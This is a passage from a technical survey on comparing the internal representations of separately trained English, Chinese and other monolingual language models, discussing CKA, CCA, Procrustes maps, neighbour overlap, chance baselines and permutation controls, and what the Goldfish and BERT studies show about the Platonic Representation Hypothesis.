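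Del and Fishel propose a simpler measure, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). It correlates each neuron's values on English sentences with the same neuron's values on the translations, takes the absolute value, and averages over all neurons. With ANC, they found that similarity rises and then falls towards the output in every released model they tried, including encoders of up to 10.7 billion parameters and decoders of up to 7.5 billion. This supports Muller and colleagues. But ANC works only within one model, because it compares each neuron with itself. Comparing English BERT with Chinese BERT still requires CCA, CKA or a related measure.

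### How one strong direction can decide the score

A small example shows how CKA can go wrong in either direction. Take four sentences and three patterns over them:

$$a=(1,-1,0,0),\qquad b=(0,0,1,-1),\qquad c=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,-1,-1).$$

Each pattern averages zero, all three have the same length, and none correlates with another. Let the two columns of model X be $s\cdot a$ and $b$, and those of model Y $s\cdot a$ and $c$. The models share pattern $a$ and nothing else, and $s$ sets how strong the shared pattern is. The variance-weighted formula for CKA then gives

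$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{s^4}{s^4+1}.$$

The similarity score rises from 0.5 at $s=1$ to 0.94 at $s=2$ and 0.9999 at $s=10$, although $b$ and $c$ are no more related at $s=10$ than at $s=1$. Model X separates sentences 3 and 4 perfectly, but model Y gives them the same vector, so no probe on Y could tell them apart. If the sentences differed in who did what to whom, only X would contain that information.

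Now stretch the unshared patterns instead, so that X has columns $a$ and $s\cdot b$ and Y has $a$ and $s\cdot c$. CKA becomes $1/(s^4+1)$, which is 0.0001 at $s=10$, although the models still share $a$. The other measures react to different degrees:

| Measure | All patterns equally strong | Shared pattern 10 times stronger | Unshared patterns 10 times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
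| PWCCA | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SVCCA (99% cut) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The last column resembles the Normformer case. Del and Fishel suspect a similar cause, that strong directions within each language lower CKA, but they did not confirm it.

Comparisons between image models and language models show a pattern similar to the middle column. *Back into Plato's Cave* compares how the two kinds of model arrange photographs and their descriptions. Their agreement is 83% to 92% of the agreement between two image models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA, which here compares the rank order of all the distances. Three directions carry 80% of the weight in CKA. With only those three, RSA is 0.75, and it falls to 0.55 as the weaker directions are added. Adding them also brings each model's arrangement closer to its own full version, so the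 weaker directions are not just noise.

A few unusual inputs can have the same effect on CKA as a strong direction. Davari and colleagues (2023) showed that moving a subset of the points changes CKA considerably. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts their further finding that the score can be raised or lowered almost at will without changing what the network does. If the same few sentences lie far from the rest in both models, the direction towards them dominates both tables of pairwise similarities, and CKA approaches 1. If they lie far out in only one model, CKA can fall sharply even though the other sentences have not moved.

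*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses a version of this test in which 98% of the points are the same in both tables, so a reliable measure should stay close to 1. The paper recommends measures that use only the order of distances, because its bounds on their error depend on the share of outliers and not on how far away they are. When comparing English and Chinese BERT, an easy precaution is to recompute the score after removing the sentences with the most extreme activations, and again after removing the strongest direction from each model.

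### Anisotropy

Language models are especially prone to this problem because their activations are usually anisotropic, meaning that they occupy a narrow cone and most of their variance lies along a few directions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 multilingual and English-centred decoders from five families, using 1,012 parallel sentences in ten languages. At the layers where languages overlapped most, the average cosine similarity between two random activations was between 0.86 and 0.99. In the multilingual model Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance.

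GMM dominance was the measure that failed most clearly. It keeps only the directions that cover 98% of the variance, fits a statistical cluster to each language, and counts how many tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own. By this measure, the multilingual model XGLM-4.5B shares as little between languages as OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English (0.03 for both). Yet when researchers fine-tuned the models on English tasks and tested them in other languages, XGLM's average accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.41 for OPT.

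High scores were unreliable too. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language. In layers with high GMM dominance, the probes did no better than chance on the few directions that the measure keeps, but were 96% to 99% accurate on the directions it discards. The models still kept the languages distinct, but in the discarded directions.

CKA did not fail as badly, but it hardly distinguished the 21 models, whose averages all fell between 0.58 and 0.73. Holmström and colleagues suggest that the shared direction of the cone inflates CKA. This can only be part of the explanation, because centring already removes any offset that all the activations share. Centring does not spread out variance that lies along a few directions, so the problem in the four-sentence example remains, but this does not explain every model's score either. At the layer in question, 20 directions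 cover 98% of the variance in BLOOM-560M, while XGLM-4.5B needs 1,702, yet both have an average CKA of 0.66.

Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting two diagnostics with every similarity score: the average cosine similarity of random pairs and the number of directions that cover most of the variance. Both are easy to compute for any model. However, the study's ranking of similarity measures may not apply to BERT, because it covered only decoders and compared languages only within one model.

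### Chance similarity

Unrelated models do not score zero on CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* cites a 2019 finding by Thompson and colleagues that CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated tables as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs. One can calculate the size of the effect exactly for shuffled pairs. Averaged over every possible pairing of $n$ inputs, linear CKA equals

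$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D_X=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along model X's principal directions and $D_Y$ is the same quantity for model Y. $D_X$ is an effective number of dimensions: it is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. The worked example in the previous section had two equally strong directions in each model and four sentences, which gives $2/3$, the average of 0.67 found there by counting.

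The formula shows that anisotropy also distorts comparisons with chance. A strong shared direction raises the score for correctly paired sentences and, by reducing $D$, lowers the score for shuffled ones. In the example with patterns $a$, $b$ and $c$, making the shared pattern ten times stronger lowers the shuffled average from 0.67 to 0.34. The gap between the two scores therefore widens even though the models have no more patterns in common than before.

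Debiased CKA removes the chance component by leaving out the diagonal entries, which compare each sentence with itself, and adjusting the centring to match. Its scores run from −1 to 1, and unrelated tables should score around 0. In the earlier example with two translations swapped, the debiased score is −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the average over all 24 pairings is exactly 0. But debiasing corrects only for chance, so it doesn't remove the effect of the strong pattern $a$, which both models really do share. With $s=10$, the debiased score is still 1.

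Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe two ways in which chance similarity can look like a trend. Wider models have more dimensions, so with a fixed number of inputs they get higher CKA scores even if they have nothing in common. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This produces 169 scores even for two BERT models, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

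They correct for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the pairing of inputs 200 times and recompute the score each time.
2. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
3. Replace the original score $s$ with $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or with zero if $s$ is below the threshold.

For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.5. If researchers report the best match over all layers, they must apply each shuffle to all layers at once and find the best match again each time. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest corrected score would bring the depth effect back.

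Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the claim that image and language models become more alike as they improve, using 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the global arrangement. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the agreement does not extend to the distances between neighbours.

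*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes the conclusion about global arrangement, arguing that calibrating the best match over layers can itself remove a trend because the chance level depends on each model's effective dimension. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and the paper could predict this drop from properties of each model taken separately. When it fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end, the calibrated trend kept its original sign. Whether global similarity grows with ability therefore remains open.

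The dispute matters less for English and Chinese BERT, which have the same width and depth. Both effects raise the pair's absolute similarity score, but neither could make the pair look more alike than another pair of BERT-base models. The effects matter much more when someone compares the BERT result with results for larger decoders.

### How the size of the test set changes neighbour scores

Nearest-neighbour overlap does better than CKA in these tests, but it can fall when there are more candidates to choose the $k$ nearest neighbours from. *Back into Plato's Cave* compares an image model, DINOv2, with a language model, OpenLLaMA, using the same 1,024 queries throughout. With $k=10$, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. With $k=1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When $k$ was always 1% of the candidates, the overlap stayed about the same.

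In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, and both models find them. With millions of candidates, the image model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they differ. The paper therefore interprets the original result as agreement on broad categories. It argues that the agreement Gröger and colleagues call local is also coarse, because they use ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is again about 1% of the set.

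*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because with more candidates the ten nearest lie closer to the query and the score tests finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* gives good evidence that scale is not the full explanation. On the same large candidate sets, pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still had an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62. Two models can therefore agree on fine distinctions, but the image and language models mostly did not.

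English and Chinese BERT are both text models, so they may behave more like the pairs of models of the same kind, but this needs testing. The usual parallel collections are too small for a strict test. With about a thousand sentences and $k=10$, a high overlap could mean only that both models put sentences about sport near other sentences about sport. Researchers should at least report both $k$ and the number of sentences, and ideally show how the overlap changes as they add sentences.

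### What each control can establish

The table lists four common controls. They answer different questions, so passing one does not make the others unnecessary.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-weight model | Repeats the comparison with untrained networks of the same design | Similarity that comes from the architecture, tokeniser and inputs without any training | Whether the models learned to represent meaning or only shallow regularities |
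| Shuffled pairs | Scrambles which sentence goes with which translation | Similarity that appears whatever the pairing | Whether the matched pairs agree because of meaning, length, names or punctuation |
| Seed baseline | Compares two models that differ only in random initialisation or data order | Blaming language for a gap that two English models would also show | Whether any further gap comes from language, translation, corpus or tokeniser |
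| Permutation test | Repeats the shuffling many times and locates the real score among the results | Chance, including the choice of the best layers if each shuffle repeats that choice | How much the models share, since one strong direction is enough to pass |

Shuffled pairs provide a floor for the score, and a seed baseline provides a rough ceiling. A score of 0.6 between English and Chinese BERT would be near the ceiling if shuffled pairs scored 0.1 and two English models trained from different seeds scored 0.65, but near the floor if those scores were 0.5 and 0.95.

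The shuffled control is the most popular of the four and the easiest to overrate. In their comparison of monolingual decoders, Zhou and colleagues keep one language's sentences in order and shuffle the other's, using a single random permutation for each pair of languages at every layer. They argue that the gap between matched and shuffled scores isolates the correspondence in meaning. But shuffling also destroys other correspondences between a sentence and its translation. Long sentences usually have long translations, questions stay questions, and numbers often stay the same.

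Sentence length is a particular concern with mean pooling. Averages over many tokens vary less than averages over few, and longer sentences also include later position vectors. Two untrained networks could therefore arrange sentences partly by length and score above the shuffled baseline. A random-weight control would detect this. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length would also help, because the baseline would then keep the length effect. Gröger and colleagues similarly say that grouped inputs need restricted permutations. Sentences from the same article are one example of such a group.

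A single permutation also doesn't show how much the baseline varies, so it can't give a significance level. With 200 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Running more permutations usually matters less than choosing what to shuffle, because with hundreds of parallel sentences even a weak similarity will be statistically significant.

### Similarity and function

A score that passes all these controls still does not identify the features two models share or establish that either model uses them. One can test this by checking whether models with similar activations also behave similarly. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) introduced a widely copied version of this test, in which the researcher picks a reference network, measures how much every other network's activations differ from the reference's, and correlates those differences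 with the differences in accuracy. A useful measure should rank the networks in much the same order as the accuracy differences do.

One experiment tested whether networks with more similar activations also had more similar accuracy on images damaged in 16 ways, such as by noise, blur or fog. The networks differed only in their random seed, and those with more similar activations were hardly more likely to be equally accurate. The rank correlations for CKA ranged from −0.15 to 0.16 and averaged less than 0.05. The average was almost the same for Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after the best rotation. Accuracy is a crude summary of behaviour, however, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

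Some of the mismatch may come from the inputs. If two pictures are nearly identical, most networks will put them close together, which raises the similarity between networks without revealing much about what they learned. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) removes the part of each network's similarities that input similarity can predict, then computes CKA on the rest. This deconfounded score tracked accuracy on damaged images better than ordinary CKA did at all five levels of damage. In comparisons of XLM-RoBERTa with copies fine-tuned in different languages, it also corresponded better to how distinct each language's text was from English. Applying the method to English and Chinese BERT would require a measure of input similarity that works for both languages, and sentence length could be a starting point.

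Holmström and colleagues ran a newer test with language models. They fine-tuned each of their 21 decoders on five English tasks and measured its accuracy in other languages. They then correlated this accuracy with the sharing measures:

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy in other languages | Tasks with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.14 | 0 of 5 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 2 of 5 |
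| ANC | 0.84 | 5 of 5 |
| Interlingual local overlap | 0.90 | 5 of 5 |

Interlingual local overlap measures how often each token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages, and how many of the other languages they cover. It was the only measure whose correlation persisted when the researchers compared models only within the same family. CKA did poorly, but it may still be useful for comparing separately trained models. Cross-lingual transfer within one model requires the languages to occupy the same coordinates, which CKA is designed to ignore. The two best measures depend on those shared coordinates, so applying them to English and Chinese BERT requires first fitting a map between the models.

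Even if similarity scores correlated perfectly with behaviour, they would not show which activations cause that behaviour. Two BERT models might both separate questions from statements along a strong direction that neither uses to predict the hidden word. A researcher has to change the activations and observe the output to learn whether the model uses them. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure CKA and then also insert activations from one model into another.

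## Similarity between models trained separately on different languages

Wu and colleagues trained BERT models on two languages at once, fine-tuned them on English tasks and tested them in the other language. Removing all shared vocabulary between the two languages lowered average accuracy on XNLI by only 1.1 points. They suspected that BERT learns similarly shaped representations from text in different languages, so a bilingual model only has to align them. If so, models trained separately on each language should also have similar internal representations despite sharing no weights, which is why they went on to study such models.

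### The 2020 experiment with BERT

To test this, they trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, with eight layers instead of 12 and 768 numbers in each activation. In some ways, these models are a better comparison than Google's two. The training text came from Wikipedia in each language. A program split the Chinese text into words first, so a Chinese model could treat 模型 ("model") as one token.

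The researchers ran parallel sentences from XNLI through the models, averaged the token vectors of each sentence, and computed CKA between English and every other language at the same layer. They included three comparisons for reference:

- A second English model, trained on the same text from a different random seed, read paraphrases of the English sentences. Its score is a ceiling that already includes the cost of rewording.
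- Bilingual models read both languages, which shows how much similarity training one model on both adds.
- An untrained network read the non-English sentences while the English side stayed trained. This gives a floor, but perhaps too low a floor, because two untrained networks might resemble each other more than either resembles a trained one.

The separately trained models had higher similarity scores than the untrained network and only slightly lower scores than the bilingual models. Similarity was highest in the first few layers and lower towards the output, and it was higher for closely related languages. The advantage of the bilingual models shrank as the languages became more distant, and Wu and colleagues conclude that using one model does little to make the representations of dissimilar languages more alike. Separate training is therefore probably not the main reason that representations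 of English and Chinese differ.

### Comparing words from a dictionary

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, measured this similarity for single words rather than sentence vectors, which mix many words. They built one vector per word by averaging its activations over up to 100 sentences that contain it. They then computed CKA on 7,000 pairs of dictionary translations, comparing an English BERT with German, Finnish, Turkish and Russian ones. All five are released 12-layer models.

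Corresponding layers were again alike, but the highest scores came from layers 5 to 8 rather than the lowest layers. For English and Russian, translations scored much higher than randomly paired words. However, this pair is a less reliable test than the others because only the Russian model was initialized from mBERT.

Even within the same models, the layers with the most similar geometry differ from the layers where knowledge about words is most accessible. Vulić and colleagues also checked how well distances between word vectors match people's judgements of similarity in meaning. For English, the correlation was 0.51 at layer 1 and 0.40 at layer 8, and in all their single-layer tests the best layer was between 1 and 5.

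### Google's English and Chinese BERT

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's case-sensitive English BERT, Google's Chinese BERT and a French BERT. The researchers divided *The Little Prince* into 1,649 matching sentences in the three languages. Each model read each sentence together with the preceding part of the story, and the researchers averaged the vectors of the sentence's tokens.

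Researchers compared models trained separately on different languages using Procrustes rotations instead of CKA. For each layer, they fitted a rotation on half of the sentences and applied it to the other half. They then correlated the rotated vectors with the other model's vectors, coordinate by coordinate, and subtracted the correlation found for untrained networks. Averaged over the language pairs, the remaining correlation was 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 in the last. Models trained on English and French were generally more similar to each other than to those trained on Chinese.

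These correlations are much smaller than a CKA of 0.8, but the two measures are not directly comparable. A rotation in 768 dimensions has about 295,000 free parameters, and 825 sentence pairs provide only about 634,000 numbers to fit them, so the fit is probably rough, which lowers the correlation on new sentences. The average also counts each of the 768 coordinates equally, whereas CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. The result shows that the two released models represent a story more similarly than untrained networks do. Because the study has no second English model, it does not show how close this similarity is to that between two separately trained English models.

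Zada and colleagues also used brain scans of 112 people who listened to the story in their native language. For each small region of a listener's brain, they fitted a linear map from the BERT vectors to the measured activity. They then applied maps fitted on English speakers to English BERT's vectors for a new part of the story. The results also predicted the average activity of Chinese and French listeners who heard that part in their own languages. Predictions across languages worked in nearly the same regions as predictions within one language (the two brain maps correlated at 0.974), but they were somewhat weaker, mainly in areas that process speech sounds.

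This is good evidence that listeners respond alike to the content of a story, but much weaker evidence about the models, because Chinese BERT isn't used when English BERT's vectors predict the brain activity of Chinese listeners. Zada and colleagues describe earlier work that found matching activity in English and Russian speakers who heard the same story, each in their own language. A map that captures any of this common response will carry over to other listeners, whichever model supplies the vectors. A more direct test would feed rotated vectors from Chinese BERT into a map fitted with English BERT. Zada and colleagues did swap one language's vectors for another's, but only within mBERT.

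### Thirty-six pairs of Goldfish

Zhou and colleagues worked with far more language pairs, using Goldfish models for nine languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese. Each model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and was trained on about 1,000 MB of text, adjusted for how much text a language needs to convey the same content. To check that the models are monolingual, they sampled 5,000 lines from each corpus. At most 0.1% of the lines in the non-English corpora were English, or about 1 MB of text.

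On FLORES, the last-layer score with position-weighted pooling averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the score for aligned words was 0.38, compared with 0.03. All 36 pairs scored above their shuffled controls. The appendix lists slightly different sentence scores, which average 0.80, compared with 0.24 for shuffled pairs, but the gap is large either way.

The score for a single pair depends heavily on the sentences. These are the appendix values for English and Chinese, always with the same two models and the same layer:

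| Parallel text | Sentences: translations / shuffled | Words: translations / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 0.82 / 0.23 | 0.37 / 0.03 |
| OPUS | 0.85 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 0.02 |
| BouQUET | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.34 / 0.04 |
| Tatoeba | 0.43 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.04 |

Tatoeba consists mostly of short everyday sentences, but that can't fully explain the lower score for English and Chinese, since English and German score 0.81 on it. The mix of simplified and traditional characters in its Chinese sentences may also contribute. Whatever the cause, no single figure describes how similar the English and Chinese models are. Hindi and Russian score 0.85 on Tatoeba, but this means little because shuffled pairs score 0.63. The shuffled score is probably that high because there are few parallel sentences for these two languages.

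Zhou and colleagues correlated the 36 scores with several measures of the distance between two languages from URIEL, a database of language features. They also measured how well each of the two models predicts text in its own language, using the average loss per sentence.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with CKA |
|---|---|
| Syntactic distance | −0.64 |
| Geographic distance | −0.44 |
| Average loss of the two models | −0.43 |
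| Distance in the language family tree | −0.37 |
| Distance between sound inventories | −0.12 (not significant) |

Models tend to be more similar when their languages have similar grammar, and also when the models predict well. The p-values are probably too low, because the 36 pairs come from only nine languages, each of which appears in eight pairs. The distances also correlate with each other, and Zhou and colleagues do not try to separate their effects.

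The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. In the appendix, all 36 sentence scores on FLORES are between 0.76 and 0.86, so even the most distant pair is far above its shuffled control. The main text gives lower scores for some distant pairs, such as 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, compared with 0.77 in the appendix.

Some of the pattern also fits explanations other than syntax. Chinese scores highest with Japanese (0.83), although the two languages order their words quite differently. They share much of their written vocabulary and a long cultural history, so their corpora may cover similar subjects. Translation may also matter, because the FLORES sentences were translated from English. A Chinese sentence and its Arabic counterpart each differ from the English original, while an English–Chinese pair contains only one translation. Pairs that include English average 0.83, and the rest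 average 0.80.

**Amount of training text.** Goldfish models also exist for 5, 10 and 100 MB of text. The average similarity between languages rose at each step from 5 to 1,000 MB, with all three ways of pooling. The models for the two smallest amounts have 39 million parameters instead of 125 million, so the step from 10 to 100 MB changes both the amount of text and the model size. Zhou and colleagues also found that, despite the tenfold difference in training text, an English model trained on 1,000 MB was more similar to the English model trained on 100 MB than to the 100 MB model of any other language.

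One research group trained all the Goldfish models with the same recipe, which could by itself make them similar. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared five models of about one billion parameters from different groups: Pythia for English, Zh-Pythia for Chinese, Tucano for Portuguese, Bielik for Polish and Minerva for Italian. The average last-layer score was 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled pairs. For the English and Chinese models, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.16 for shuffled pairs.

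Zhou and colleagues describe these models as sharing no architecture, but the English and Chinese models have the same design, with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. This doesn't seem to have raised their similarity score much, since the English and Portuguese models scored 0.84 with different architectures. The lowest scores all involve Polish. The Polish model scored 0.67 with the English one, lower than the Chinese model did, even though Polish is more closely related to English. With only one model per language, it is impossible to tell whether the low scores come from the language or the model.

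### Why sentences score higher than words

A short calculation shows how large the effect of averaging can be. Suppose a word's vector is the sum of two parts. One reflects the topic of the sentence, and both models arrange it alike. The other reflects the individual word, and the models arrange it in unrelated ways. Let the word part have three times the variance of the topic part, with both spread evenly over equally many dimensions. Leaving chance aside, CKA between the word vectors is

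$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+3^2}=0.10 .$$

Now average 20 words. They all share the topic part, so its variance stays at 1. The word parts largely cancel, and their variance falls from 3 to 3/20 = 0.15. CKA between the sentence vectors is

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.98 .$$

These two models are similar only in how they represent topics, yet they would score as almost identical when compared on sentences. Real models surely have more in common, but sentence scores alone cannot show it.

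Word vectors are also harder to compare in decoders, because a decoder's last layer has to predict the next token. Its vector for "model" mostly serves to predict whatever follows "model", which changes in a translation with a different word order. The words to the left, the only context a decoder can use, also differ. This would make word scores fall furthest for languages that order words differently, which fits the appendix results on FLORES. The score for English and French drops from 0.86 for sentences to 0.54 for words, and the score for English and Japanese from 0.82 to 0.37. Errors in the automatic word alignment probably lower the word scores further, and are also likely to be more common for distant languages.

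A word score of 0.38, against 0.03 for the shuffled control, is still a clear signal. But the control pairs words from different sentences, so it removes agreement about topic as well as agreement about words. Shuffling words only within each sentence would separate the two.

### Why the layer patterns disagree

The studies reach four different conclusions about which layers are most alike across languages. In a fifth comparison, Zhou and colleagues compare models of the same language from different developers.

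| Study | Models | What was compared | Most similar layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 8-layer BERTs | Sentence averages, CKA | The first few |
| Vulić and colleagues | 12-layer BERTs | Dictionary words, CKA | 5 to 8 |
| Zada and colleagues | 12-layer BERTs | Sentence averages, correlation after rotation, minus untrained baseline | Later middle |
| Zhou and colleagues | Goldfish, English and French | Sentences and words, CKA | Little difference |
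| Zhou and colleagues | Goldfish and Pythia, same language | Sentences, CKA | First and last |

Three of these patterns appear among encoders alone, so part of the contrast between the 2020 encoders and the 2026 decoders must come from what the researchers measured, not just from model type. Zada and colleagues subtract the score of untrained networks at each layer. If untrained networks are most alike near the input, where word identity and length have been mixed the least, subtracting their score would turn a falling curve into a rising one. Pooling does not explain the flat profile of Goldfish, because the profile also appears with mean pooling.

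The last row suggests that the flat profile may come from the recipe the Goldfish models share rather than from decoders in general. Zhou and colleagues compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, an English model from a different developer that has the same number of layers and the same width but a different tokeniser, training text and training procedure. The two models were similar at the input and output but less so in between, and two Chinese models showed the same pattern. The English and French Goldfish models, by contrast, stay about equally alike throughout. A shared recipe is not enough to produce a flat profile, however, because Wu and colleagues also used a single recipe and did not get one.

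Differences in architecture could contribute. BERT normalises the sum of a layer's input and output, whereas GPT-style models such as Goldfish normalise only each sublayer's input and leave the running sum unnormalised. In GPT-style models, a strong direction that appears early can therefore persist to the end and keep CKA at the same level throughout. No one has tested this on these models. For now, anyone claiming that two models are most alike at a certain depth should state the measure, the unit of text and the training recipe.

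### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues present their results as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper of the same name. According to the hypothesis, as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data, even if they learn from different kinds of data. For example, a photograph of a cat, an English sentence about it and a Chinese sentence about it all reflect the same animal. Most tests of the hypothesis have compared images with text, and comparing separately trained monolingual models extends these tests to different languages.

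The evidence supports two of the hypothesis's predictions reasonably well. Models that share no parameters or training text represent translated sentences far more similarly than shuffled ones. Within the Goldfish family, models also become more similar with more training text. However, when model size also changes, the chance effects that Gröger and colleagues describe could explain part of a trend in CKA.

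The evidence on larger models is weaker. Zhou and colleagues state that similarity grows with model scale, but the models with about a billion parameters are no more alike than the small ones. The English and Chinese models score 0.70 at the larger size and 0.82 in Goldfish. The larger models differ in training text and developer, so this result neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis.

A third prediction remains untested. If models converge on a representation of the world rather than of features of text, syntactic distance should have less influence as they improve. This could be tested by repeating the correlation for Goldfish models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 MB of text.

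The same results could also arise if the models share little more than regularities in the text they learned from. Besides the surface properties that shuffling destroys, a sentence and its translation share a topic, and their words occur together in similar patterns in both languages. Any competent model of text would reflect these regularities, so two such models would arrange translations alike. Zada and colleagues acknowledge related limits in their study. The book they used is a simple story for children and young adults, its translators aimed to preserve the meaning, and the similarity between related languages could partly reflect the topics that people write about in them.

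The results for the lowest layer favour this reading. Before the first layer, no token's vector contains information from other tokens. The average of the vectors is therefore close to a list of the words in the sentence, and is nearly the same for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The Goldfish models are about as alike at this point as at the last layer, and in Wu and colleagues' BERT models the earliest layers are the most alike. Most of the score could therefore come from which words a sentence contains. Later layers might reach the same score because the models represent more than the words in similar ways, but CKA cannot distinguish these cases.

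Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that they predict shared statistics, because people everywhere write about the same world and so use words together in similar patterns. That is fair, and the two readings therefore differ more about how far the models agree than about why. Researchers could test how far the agreement goes by using parallel sentences that describe different events with the same words, or by comparing the models with simple word counts. If tables of word counts in English and Chinese gave a CKA near 0.8, the similarity between the two models would be little evidence of what they had learned beyond vocabulary.

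## Mapping one model's activations into another model

A CKA of 0.82 between an English and a Chinese model suggests that some transformation would align their activations, but it doesn't identify that transformation. Researchers can fit one by finding the function that best maps one model's sentence vectors to the other's, then test it on sentences left out of the fitting. If a new English sentence is mapped closer to its Chinese translation than to any of a thousand other sentences, the two models represent that sentence in corresponding ways.

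A successful map is stronger evidence that two models' activations are similar than a high CKA score. One strong direction that both models share can push CKA close to 1, but that direction alone can't identify one sentence among a thousand, because many sentences have similar positions along it. Researchers can also use a map to feed one model's activations into the other and test whether they still work there.

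Testing on new sentences is essential because an unconstrained linear map, like CCA, can fit a few hundred sentences perfectly even if the targets are random.

### Finding the best rotation

Take the two centred tables from before, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per sentence. The Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection $W$ that brings $XW$ as close as possible to $Y$:

$$\min_{W^TW=I}\ \|XW-Y\|_F^2 ,$$

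where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. Multiplying out gives

$$\|XW\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^TX^TY),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation leaves lengths alone, so $\|XW\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2$ whatever $W$ is. Only the last term depends on $W$, and the problem becomes one of making the trace as large as possible.

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Here it gives $X^TY=U\Sigma V^T$, where $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i\ge 0$. Matrices inside a trace can move from the front to the back, so

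$$\mathrm{tr}(W^TU\Sigma V^T)=\mathrm{tr}(V^TW^TU\,\Sigma)=\sum_i z_{ii}\,\sigma_i,\qquad Z=V^TW^TU .$$

$Z$ is a product of rotations and therefore a rotation itself, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every $z_{ii}$ equals 1, which makes $Z$ the identity matrix. Solving $V^TW^TU=I$ for $W$ gives

$$W=UV^T .$$

The four-sentence example from earlier makes a quick check. Model X had the vectors $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$ and model Y the same vectors turned by 90 degrees. Then

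$$X^TY=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\-2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both singular values are 2, and $W$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, as it should. The remaining error is $\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\sum_i\sigma_i=4+4-8=0$.

The same singular values appear in CKA, whose numerator is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$. If a shared direction is ten times stronger than another in both models, its singular value is 100 times larger, so it counts 100 times as much in the rotation's fit and 10,000 times as much in CKA.

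### Maps with more freedom

An affine map, $XW+b$, allows any matrix $W$ and adds a fixed offset $b$, so it can stretch, shear or flatten the space as well as rotate it. In the version of the example where model Y's second axis is three times longer, the best rotation leaves an error of 8 and the best affine map leaves none. A small neural network can also bend the space. Between two models with 768 coordinates, an affine map has about 591,000 free parameters, roughly twice as many as a rotation. A network with one hidden layer of the same width has about 1.2 million.

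If a rotation maps one model's activations onto another's, the models have similar geometry. If only an affine map works, the first model's activations contain linearly accessible information about the second's, perhaps in quite different proportions. A neural network map is harder to interpret because the network might do some processing that the source model never did.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares a trained map of this kind with an untrained network of the same design. That baseline shows whether fitting the map helped. Testing whether the source model's own training helped would require fitting the same kind of map from a source model with random weights. The test also has 20 candidate questions, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a thousand candidates.

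### Word translation, sentence retrieval and a borrowed parser

Wu and colleagues fitted rotations between the eight-layer BERT models that they had trained on separate languages, and tested them in three ways.

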